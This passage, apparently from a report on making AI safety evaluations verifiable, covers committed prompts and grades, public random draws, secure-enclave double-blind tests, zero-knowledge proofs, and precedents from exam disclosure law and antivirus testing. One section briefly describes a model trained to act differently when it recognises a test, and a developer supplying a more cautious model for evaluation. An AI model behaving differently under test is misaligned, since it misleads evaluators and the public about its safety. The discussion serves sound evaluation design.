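Fixing the grades early is most useful when an evaluator compares rival products. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven language models grade the same answers with and without knowing which model had written them. Some graders changed their scores when they knew. The study had only 58 questions and made dozens of comparisons, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Pardasani and Singh propose that each grader commit to a score before learning which model wrote the answer. The salt is essential because a score is easy to guess.

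A commitment to a transcript shows that nobody has edited the file since the commitment was made, but the evaluator could have invented the model's reply before then. The developer can check the reply against its own logs.

### Letting a public random number choose

In an earlier example, an evaluator held 20,000 prompts and drew 1,000 for each test. If it makes the draw in private, it can repeat it until it gets a set that suits its purpose. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a procedure that prevents this, using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals:

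1. The evaluator publishes a statement S, which sets out exactly how it will turn a random value into a selection and names a future time.
2. At that time, everyone reads the beacon's value R.
3. The evaluator calculates a seed, Hash(S, R), and feeds it into the published procedure, which returns a list of item numbers.

Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same list. If S includes the commitments to all 20,000 prompts, the evaluator cannot change the prompts once it knows which ones will count. The developer sees the numbers of the chosen prompts but not their wording. The random value can come from a beacon or, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests, from another public value that is hard to guess, such as a lottery result.

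NIST warns that a selection can fail in ways nobody foresaw. A chosen prompt might refer to a feature that the developer has since removed. The evaluator should say in advance how such a prompt will be replaced, for example by using the next number in the draw.

An evaluator that backdated its commitment could choose its items after seeing the random value. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues' system, NoCherry, has the evaluator send its commitments to several independent servers, each of which records the time and signs a receipt. The random value comes from a beacon that many organisations run together and that publishes a new value every three seconds. The draw uses the value published two rounds after the one current when the evaluator signed, and servers must reject commitments that arrive too late.

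This rule keeps the servers from using different values, which would let the evaluator choose its preferred draw. When the researchers instead let three servers each take the next value, with arrival times spread over three seconds, the servers disagreed in all 60 trials. Under the fixed rule, servers that accepted a commitment never disagreed. If readers require a receipt from every server on an agreed list, one honest server is enough to prevent backdating.

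### How many items to open

A public draw can also choose items for a reviewer to inspect after the test. If k of the n items are faulty and the evaluator opens m at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. In the invented test of 1,000 prompts, suppose 50 are faulty because the wording is ambiguous or the scoring rule is wrong. Opening 60 at random finds at least one of them about 96% of the time.

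| Faulty items among 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 60 opened | With 140 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 46% | 78% |
| 20 | 71% | 95% |
| 50 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The invented chatbot fell 20 replies short of a pass, so 20 faulty items could have changed the verdict. A reviewer who opened 60 items at random would miss all 20 more than a quarter of the time. If the reviewer found nothing wrong with those 60, the test could still contain as many as 47 faulty items, at 95% confidence.

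A developer disputing a fail would learn more from a sample of the failures. Suppose graders wrongly failed 20 of the 70 replies. Opening ten failures at random would reveal at least one mistake about 97% of the time, which would justify rechecking the other 60. The evaluator must commit to its grades before the draw, or it could quietly correct the weak ones first. Parents would want the evaluator to open some of the 930 passes too, because lenient grading makes a product look safer than it is.

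*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, warns that a dishonest evaluator could show auditors a good set of items and use a worse one in the test. A chatbot's developer can check for this simply by searching its logs for the opened prompts to see whether the evaluator ever sent them.

The same search can expose prompts the evaluator meant to keep secret. Once the developer finds an opened prompt, it can identify the account that sent it and read everything else from that account. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent 450 prompts from one account after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so opening any one of them could expose the other 449. An evaluator that plans to open items should spread its prompts over many accounts or retire every item sent from the same account as an opened one.

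Random opening also checks only the items in the commitment. If, before committing, the evaluator had thrown out 300 prompts that most chatbots handle well, no draw would reveal it. Karamuk and colleagues leave this to be checked with outside evidence, such as a published rule for choosing items.

### Sealed exams

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose committing to a whole test, using it once and then publishing all of it. They compare this to a supervised school exam and have built a prototype called PeerBench. Contributors write tests and commit to the questions and the scoring program. While a test is live, reviewers see small random portions in a format that is harder to copy, such as images. Each model takes each test once. After a test is retired, the platform publishes the questions, replies, scores and reviews, and never uses the test to score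 another model.

Wohnig and colleagues say the fairest arrangement would be to write the questions before any of the models came out, test every model at the same time and then discard the questions. But developers would have to wait for the next exam, and contributors would have to keep writing new questions, so the prototype tests models on request. A company's new model may then face questions that one of its earlier models has already received.

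Cruz and Aji propose an occasional event in which even the types of task stay secret until scoring. The organisers would publish the hash of an encrypted archive containing the tasks and scoring code, and would test every entry with the same program. If they found a scoring bug, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. The tasks and code would become public two to four weeks after the results. A single hash is enough for this plan because the organisers intend to open the whole archive, but it would not let them open only a random sample. The paper reports no trial of the plan.

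Both plans depend on developers submitting a model, while a consumer group tests whatever ordinary users receive. The group could still commit to its prompts, use them once and publish them. The developer could then see the prompt and grade for each of the 70 failures and dispute any of them. This could happen only after the rating appeared, so the group would need to accept corrections for some weeks. It would also need new prompts for every test.

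### A fixed test can still be a bad one

At least two benchmarks from 2026 used hashes to fix their contents. *Know2Guess* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise the limits of their knowledge, hashed its questions, prompts, grader and scoring code before scoring any model. It accepted a results file only if the file's hash for the questions matched the original, and it later released everything.

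*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) did the same for a test that stays secret. Its 1,200 items cover medical physics tasks, such as calculating a radiation dose or finding the mistake in a colleague's calculation. Nusrat published one hash that fixes the numbers in every item, and others that fix the wording and the grading program.

After testing the models, Nusrat read the radiation-protection report behind some of the items and found that those items misstated one of its rules and left another point open. The program had marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, but four of those nine followed the report. The hashes proved that nobody had changed the items, but the items had been faulty from the start.

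Nusrat kept the original grading and reported how much the two faults mattered. A safety evaluator could similarly publish the original score beside the corrected one. But if the correction turned a fail into a pass, the evaluator should also change the rating, because the commitment doesn't justify keeping a wrong verdict.

### A register of planned tests

An evaluator can also commit to several tests and report only one. Suppose a chatbot handles 96% of crisis prompts correctly and needs 95% to pass. It would fail a test of 1,000 prompts by bad luck about one time in 20. A hostile evaluator that committed to ten such tests and ran them all would get at least one failure about 40% of the time, and the commitment to that test would be genuine. A friendly evaluator could find a lucky pass for a weak product in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI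 Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

Repeated draws cause a similar problem when an evaluator opens items. It could commit to the same 1,000 prompts ten times with different salts, get ten different samples and show the reviewer the best one. If 50 prompts were faulty, the chance of getting at least one sample without any of them would rise from 4% to 35%. NoCherry's servers therefore accept only one commitment under each name, and readers check directly with the servers whether the evaluator has abandoned an earlier draw. But an evaluator could start again under a new name or signing key, and Karamuk and colleagues have not yet built the public log needed to detect missing entries.

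A public register of planned tests would address both problems. The evaluator would enter every test before starting it, and would later have to add the result or explain why it abandoned the test. A reader who found ten entries and only one result would have reason to be suspicious. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, already includes an item on whether a dated public plan existed before the evaluators built the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require such plans and argues that they should, though it acknowledges that registration can make projects longer and more stressful.

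If a consumer group's register entry named the product and the test dates, the developer would know when to look for test accounts. The group could instead publish a salted commitment to the product's name, along with a deadline for opening it. The register would also have to verify who is behind each entry, so that an evaluator could not hide abandoned tests under another name.

An evaluator could still try its prompts in private and register the test only after seeing the product fail. Drawing the final prompts at random after registration removes most of this advantage, because the evaluator can no longer choose the prompts that made the product fail. Once the prompts are revealed, the developer might also find earlier copies in its logs, which could be a sign of private testing. Some of these copies would come from honest trial runs, so evaluators should declare those in the register.

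## Running secret questions on a secret model inside secure hardware

A commitment stops an evaluator from changing its prompts, but the developer's computers still receive every prompt when the test runs. The evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own computers if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. But the makers of most commercial chatbots keep their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, as trade secrets.

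Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. They give each side two sets of information: P, which it wants to keep private, and R, which it requires from the other side. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

Developers hide the model's weights, and often its architecture and the details of its safety measures. Evaluators need to know which version they are testing, and some want to test a version without safeguards or see the model's internal calculations. Evaluators hide their prompts, but developers want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to monitor those prompts.

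Bucknall and colleagues found that many technical proposals for private audits protected only the developer. Several required the developer to approve the audit code or assumed that the developer could see the whole audit.

### How an enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave is a part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while it processes it and can prove what software it is running. Both sides can send their secrets into an enclave without showing them to each other. Trask and colleagues explain how this works, starting with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip:

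1. The chip derives a private key from its secret numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Even the owner of the computer would find only scrambled data there. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
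3. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the testing program, hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes, which are called measurements.
4. The evaluator and the developer each ask for the signed measurements. They include a new random number in the request, so nobody can answer with an old report, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
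5. If everything matches, they upload the prompts and the model through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Checking the signed measurements is called remote attestation. It confirms that the enclave is running a particular program, but that program could still expose the prompts. For example, if it allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in and copy them. Both sides therefore need to inspect the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that they get the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. The chip's lowest-level firmware is closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

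The developer's program for running the model may also contain trade secrets, but the evaluator can't safely approve code it can't read. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide the sensitive parts. A tool then confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way. To check that the two programs work together, each side can first give the other a fake model or fake prompts to test with.

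### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's test. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

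The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. The tester could also see the model's full architecture, which a commercial developer would probably want to hide. Nothing in the trial was confidential, so neither organisation had to decide whether to trust the system with something valuable.

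### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind made that decision in 2026 with one of its smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the result on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the prompts.

MLCommons supplied prompts from the reserve of its AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed. The prompts covered self-harm, hate speech, violent crime, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Google loaded the model into an enclave on a single H100 in its own cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the submissions and approvals.

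The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January to promote outside audits of AI companies. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies. Its own staff then judged the replies, instead of the grader models that MLCommons normally uses.

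Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test on the same model, using private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies in either test.

Trask and colleagues' paper on the pilot does not report scores, the number of prompts, or how often AVERI's graders agreed. The pilot is therefore evidence that a large developer and an outside evaluator can agree to run such a test, but a parent cannot learn from it how safe Gemini is.

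### How much AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues are open about three weaknesses in the set-up:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with public libraries would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of it, and the approved-list check could not cover all of it either. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses a private signing key. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated its build process, but nobody else can build the system and get the same hash.
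- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses matter more because Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. In this pilot, the cloud provider was the company AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from. Nothing suggests that Google read them, but AVERI relied on Google's good faith more than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

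Using another company's cloud instead of the developer's would remove much of the problem. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave, and neither had a model or a test to protect. An evaluator could also use the developer's cloud but insist on an independent verifier.

### Cost, size and security flaws

Enclaves used to be too slow for large tests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. This setup produced fewer than two tokens, or pieces of words, per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU produced about 200 tokens per second and cost 12 cents per 100,000.

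Enclaves on GPUs have removed most of that slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spread over eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. The paper puts the usual slowdown at 5–7%. It rose to 33–38% when Pour Demain used a tool that reads the model's internal calculations, because the tool makes the main processor and the GPUs exchange many more messages, which the enclave must encrypt. A test of crisis replies doesn't need such a tool, so only the smaller slowdown would apply.

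Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles. Both would be a heavy burden for a consumer group that wants to test five chatbots a year.

An enclave can also have security flaws. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed its privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An evaluator might guard against such flaws by running the same test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a reader can then rely on whichever manufacturer's attestation she trusts, but that a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the prompts or the model.

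### Proving the result with mathematics instead

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI test, the statement would be that a model whose weights match a published commitment gave a certain reply to a certain prompt, and nobody would have to trust a chip manufacturer to verify this.

A simple check gives an idea of how this is possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C. Instead of repeating the whole multiplication, a sceptic can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

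A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far less work, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. If the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C has at most a 1 in p chance of passing. The proof system Sable (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Full proof systems use more elaborate checks that require the sceptic to have only a commitment to the weights. Zero-knowledge systems also add random values to hide the weights.

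These proofs have become practical for much larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for versions of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an older system, zkLLM. Solberg describes Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve system. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Proof system | Model | Time to produce the proof |
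|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second |

Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but costs only 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg intends it for open-weight models, which an evaluator could download and test privately anyway. Sable could still help check that a company offering an open model runs the version it advertises.

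Sable also replaces the model with a simplified version that uses only whole numbers, and its proof covers that version. The simplified Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Unless the developer also gives users the simplified version, the proof does not cover the model they use.

FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg, who works on a rival system, notes several gaps. By default, each proof covers a single token, and an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete. In a crisis test, such a cut could remove a hotline number, which often comes at the end.

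Checks can be faster if the developer gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to every step of the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then revealing only the values along a path through the network. These values include some of the model's weights.

A more basic drawback is that all these systems expose an evaluator's secret prompts to the developer, whose computers have to receive them to run the model and produce the proof. The only thing a zero-knowledge proof can hide here is the model. It would suit retired prompts better, when the evaluator only needs to verify which model answered them.

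### Which disputes an enclave can settle

An enclave can largely settle an objection that the evaluator tested the wrong version. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the items to the final result. If the evaluator has already published a commitment to its items, the enclave could also confirm that it received the same ones.

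Testing in an enclave gives the developer a chance to cheat that it doesn't have when testers open ordinary accounts. The developer supplies the model and knows a test is coming, so it could submit a more cautious model than the one it sells. Schnabl and colleagues would prevent this by also running the public version in an enclave, which would not start unless the model's hash matched that of the tested model. The Gemini pilot had no such check for users.

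Even a matching hash does not rule out a model trained to behave differently when it recognises a test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new chips that could verify facts about a model's training, but calls this kind of deception a very difficult open problem. Checking for it without exposing private training details would be even harder.

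Enclaves could make old results much easier to reproduce. In the invented dispute, the researcher couldn't query the old chatbot to find out why her score differed from the evaluator's. A developer that had kept the old weights could load them into an enclave, which would confirm they had the same hash as the model in the original test. The researcher could then run the same prompts on the same model.

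The developer would find it harder to dispute grades after a double-blind test because it would have no record of the conversations. If the evaluator said the chatbot gave dangerous advice about an overdose, the developer couldn't look up the reply. To address this, the enclave could sign a hash of each prompt and its reply. Anyone the evaluator later showed a disputed conversation could then confirm that the evaluator had not altered it.

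Whether anyone can review the grading also depends on what leaves the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only one overall result, so nobody could regrade individual replies. AVERI received the replies, which makes a review possible. But every hash and signature would still have been valid if AVERI's staff had wrongly failed 20 good replies or if 20 of the prompts had been ambiguous.

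Secrecy can also keep a developer from spotting mistakes in the evaluators' method. Bucknall and colleagues cite an early audit by the outside evaluator now called METR, after which Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They argue that the developer can instead give evaluators more information about the model, which preserves the evaluators' independence. This works for facts about how a product operates, such as the delay in ChatGPT's parental alerts, but not for a badly worded prompt, because someone has to read the prompt to notice the problem.

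For a consumer test, the largest gap is between the model and the product. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without the accounts, age settings and parental controls that a family would use. A developer could also load its filters and standing instructions into the enclave, and the measurements would then cover them. Zero-knowledge proofs may also come to cover more than the model, since *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends them to hidden instructions, tool use and conversations with several turns. But a parental alert in ChatGPT depends on linked accounts and human reviewers, which a developer could not put inside an enclave.

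An evaluator could draw two random sets of prompts from its bank, run one on the model in an enclave, and send the other to the product through ordinary accounts. If the product scored much better, its filters and instructions would probably be the reason. If it scored much worse, the developer might have supplied a different model for the enclave, or one of the product's filters might be replacing good replies with refusals. The evaluator would have to treat the prompts sent through accounts as exposed, but it could reuse the enclave set.

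## Showing the questions to a neutral reviewer, or to the developer afterwards

Even if a secure enclave hides the prompts from the developer, someone still has to read the conversations to find ambiguous prompts and grading mistakes. The evaluator can let an outside expert read the conversations in confidence, or show them to the developer after the test is over. Employers, university entrance exam boards and antivirus laboratories have all used some form of limited disclosure.

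### A union asks for an aptitude test

In 1971 the Detroit Edison power company invited applications for six jobs maintaining instruments at its plant in Monroe, Michigan. Ten employees there applied and took an aptitude test. None reached the pass mark of 10.3, and the company gave the jobs to other people. The employees' union filed a grievance, arguing that the test was unfair and that the company had passed over senior staff. It also asked to see the test.

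At the 1978 U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board*, the company's lawyer said it had given the union two studies of how well the test predicted job performance, 146 sample questions, an explanation of the scoring, and the applicants' scores without their names. The company withheld the real questions, the completed answer sheets and the scores with names attached. It later offered to show the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union declined, saying it shouldn't have to hire an outsider for ordinary grievance work.

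The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to give the test questions, answer sheets and named scores directly to the union. It barred the union from copying the test or showing it to anyone likely to take it. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1979), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Board had abused its discretion by ordering direct delivery of the questions and answer sheets. They wrote that restrictions on the union were "only as effective as the sanctions available to enforce them". They doubted that a court could punish the union for ignoring the restrictions, and thought an accidental leak was the most realistic danger. A larger majority also let the company withhold the named scores unless the employees consented.

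The court ruled only that the Board could not order the test delivered directly to the union with so little protection for it. The court did not require the union to hire a psychologist.

Justice White, dissenting in *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, thought the majority had exaggerated the danger of a leak. The union had dealt with the company for decades and would not want to ruin that relationship, and its own members would resent a leak that helped other applicants. He also argued that a compulsory expert would take over part of the union's job, and that the expense might discourage the union from asking for the test at all. Some mistakes could be found without an expert, because the multiple-choice papers had been marked by hand.

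An AI developer has a weaker claim than the union to see the questions itself. The majority worried that union members might take the test later, and a developer's products will certainly take it. White's point about expense also matters less for a large company, though it could matter a great deal for a small one.

An AI evaluator has a weaker case than Detroit Edison for withholding the questions from everyone. The company's lawyer said that people who scored above the pass mark had an 80% chance of doing the job well, and people below it had an 80% chance of doing it badly. With evidence like that, a critic has less need to inspect the questions. The lawyer accepted that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist chosen by the union. Tests of AI replies to people in crisis rarely come with evidence that high scores predict better help for real users, so critics have more need to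 check whether the prompts and grades are sound.

The justices' concern about sanctions also suggests choosing a reviewer who can be punished for leaking the questions. In *Randy's Trucking v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court allowed a plaintiff's lawyer to receive raw data from a psychological test under a protective order, because a court could punish the lawyer for breaking it. An evaluator could similarly insist on a reviewer who signs a contract with penalties and belongs to a profession with its own confidentiality rules.

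### New York's truth-in-testing law

A neutral expert may miss the same mistake that the test's writers missed, but a developer whose model has just lost marks has a stronger reason to look for it.

New York gave students that opportunity by law in 1979, after a campaign by consumer and civil-rights groups. The law covers admissions tests that students pay to take, including the SAT. According to Education Week (1990), students could obtain their questions, their own answers and the correct answers. Testing companies also had to send the state their studies of whether the tests were valid and fair. New York State's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023), the main section of the law, requires a company to file the scored questions, the acceptable answers and the rules for converting marks into final scores within 30 days of releasing results.

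The best-known error came from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, in October 1980. One question described a pyramid with a square base and four equilateral triangles for sides, and a second solid made of four triangles of the same size. It asked how many faces would be exposed if the two were joined at a triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the solids have nine faces between them and two disappear where they touch. Daniel Lowen, a student in Florida, had answered five. Once he could see how the testers had marked his paper, he showed that five was correct, because neighbouring triangles line up to form a single flat face on two sides of the joined solid. The testers raised about 240,000 scores.

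Professional reviewers had approved the faulty question, and a psychologist hired by a union might have approved it too. This is good evidence for letting the tested party see the questions, although we can't tell from one famous error how many others the tested party would find.

Nobody can safely reuse a disclosed question. If an AI evaluator with 20,000 prompts used 1,000 in each test and then published them, its stock would last for 20 tests. Disclosing only 70 failures each time would make the stock last for about 285 tests, but the evaluator would have to write hard replacements to keep later tests equally difficult.

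The testing companies argued in court that they owned the questions. In January 1990 a federal judge ruled that New York's disclosure requirements conflicted with copyright law. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that in April the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, and other testing organisations sued for permission to offer some exams in the state without disclosing them. An appeals court overturned the January ruling in 1991 because the judge had decided without a trial whether disclosure was fair use, which copyright law permits.

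New York's current law is a compromise. According to the New York State Senate's text, a company must disclose some test forms and announce in advance the dates on which it will use them. It can withhold other forms from students, but must file them with the state's education commissioner within three years.

An AI evaluator could adopt the same arrangement by opening one test a year and keeping the rest closed. It should choose which test to open by a public random draw after it has fixed the prompts, or it might save its best ones for that test. The evaluator could also give its closed tests to a public body, but for a chatbot, three years is too long to wait. By then, finding a scoring error could no longer help a developer that had lost customers over it.

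The original law also exempted unscored questions that companies used to compare the difficulty of different forms of a test. An evaluator could keep 100 such prompts secret and include them in every test without counting them in the score. The developer's computers would still receive those prompts, so the evaluator would have to replace them occasionally too.

### What antivirus vendors can see after a test

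Antivirus laboratories disclose less than New York's law requires, and they disclose it to the company whose product they tested. AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, runs malicious files against each product and counts how many the product stops. Afterwards, each vendor can review the files its own product missed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*. The laboratory welcomes objections but makes the final decision on whether a file is malicious, and it concedes that some of its decisions may be imperfect.

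An antivirus laboratory loses little by disclosing the files a product missed, because criminals constantly produce new malware and the laboratory wants current files for its next test anyway. Disclosure also helps the public, because the vendor can then protect its customers from malware already in circulation. But a chatbot developer that writes a good answer to one crisis prompt helps almost nobody, since real users will describe their crises in other words. The developer has to work out why its chatbot failed, and a group of similar failures is more useful for that than any single prompt.

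AMTSO, an association of antivirus vendors and testers, sets rules for such tests in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). Under version 1.2, a tester must send vendors a test plan at least five business days before the test starts. The plan describes the method, the scoring, and how the tester will collect and check its malicious files, but it does not have to identify the files.

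A vendor can then become a "participant". It must disclose any conflict of interest, any feature it knows prevents accurate testing, and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. In return, it can inspect how the tester has configured its product and publish comments on the test. The tester can't charge for this status.

The standard makes a dispute process optional, so it gives vendors no right to dispute individual results. A tester that offers one can restrict it to participants or to paying clients, as long as the plan says so, and can demand evidence that an objection is legitimate. It must keep the available logs until all disputes are finished.

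Letting only paying clients dispute results can distort a comparison. Suppose two chatbots each score 930 out of 1,000, and graders wrongly failed 20 replies from each. If only one developer pays for a review, its chatbot rises to 950 while the equally good rival stays at 930.

Participant status is free, but vendors do not always take it. In AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), a test under version 1.3, two of the eight vendors were participants. The others may still have dealt with the laboratory informally. The final comment period ran from August 24, the day the results came out, to September 1. Comments at that stage can inform readers but come too late to keep a mistake from being published.

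### NSS Labs against CrowdStrike and AMTSO

AMTSO wrote its standard during a bitter argument about testing. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired the testing firm NSS Labs to evaluate its Falcon software privately, and was unhappy with the work. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through another company and included it in a public test, which ranked it 12th of 13 products, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

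CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10, 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present the results at a conference. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. He reasoned that if the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and readers would learn how far to trust NSS Labs in future. He also reasoned that a delay would hurt NSS Labs more, because few people want test results for an old version of a product. He described the results as "likely true and legitimately obtained data".

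NSS Labs retracted its inaccurate test results for CrowdStrike Falcon in May 2019 as part of a settlement, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs said that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". The two sides may have negotiated the wording, but the configuration fault is specific, and CrowdStrike could have found it by inspecting the configuration, without seeing any of the malicious files. AMTSO's standard now gives participants the right to make that inspection.

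The judge was probably right to let NSS Labs publish, because a court can't examine a technical test properly in four days. But public rebuttal took 27 months to produce a correction, when a reviewer both sides had agreed on could have checked the settings in an afternoon.

In September 2018 NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that vendors had agreed to boycott testers that did not follow AMTSO's standard. It also said that test plans sent out in advance let vendors tailor their products to the test, and that vendors could outvote testers within AMTSO. Of the 15 people listed as working on version 1.2 of the standard, ten came from vendors and two from testing laboratories, which lends the last claim some support.

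In August 2019, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (2019) but allowed NSS Labs to file a revised complaint. She noted that the standard was voluntary and that the complaint gave no facts to show that AMTSO or ESET had joined a boycott. ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs dropped the case that December and said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" (NSS Labs, 2019).

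So no court decided whether advance plans help vendors cheat. The risk depends on what a plan contains. A vendor that knows the testers will use an updated copy of Windows learns little about which files to block, but a vendor that knows where the testers get their files could obtain the same files first. Similarly, disclosing the pass mark and account settings for a chatbot evaluation is harmless, but disclosing which forum the evaluator takes its examples from is risky.

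### How much a reviewer has to read

The invented chatbot handled 930 of 1,000 crisis prompts correctly and needed 95% to pass. Its developer can win in two ways. If a reviewer finds that graders wrongly failed 20 good replies, the score rises to 950. If she instead finds that some prompts were faulty and strikes them out, the developer needs 22 of them, because 930 out of 979 is just under 95% and 930 out of 978 is just over. When r replies become passes and s failed prompts are struck out, the chatbot passes if

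(930 + r) / (1,000 − s) ≥ 0.95, which is the same as r + 0.95s ≥ 20

All the prompts that could help the developer are among the 70 failures, which are 7% of the test. A clinician spending ten minutes on each failure could read them all in about 12 hours, compared with about four working weeks for the whole test.

But reading only the failures favours the developer. Suppose graders wrongly failed 20 good replies and wrongly passed 20 bad ones. The mistakes cancel out, so the original score of 930 was right. A reviewer who saw only the failures would correct the 20 wrong fails but miss the 20 wrong passes, turning a deserved fail into a pass.

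Faulty prompts raise the same difficulty. If a prompt is too ambiguous to count against the chatbot, a similar prompt that the chatbot happened to pass should not count in its favour.

| What the reviewer finds | Corrected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
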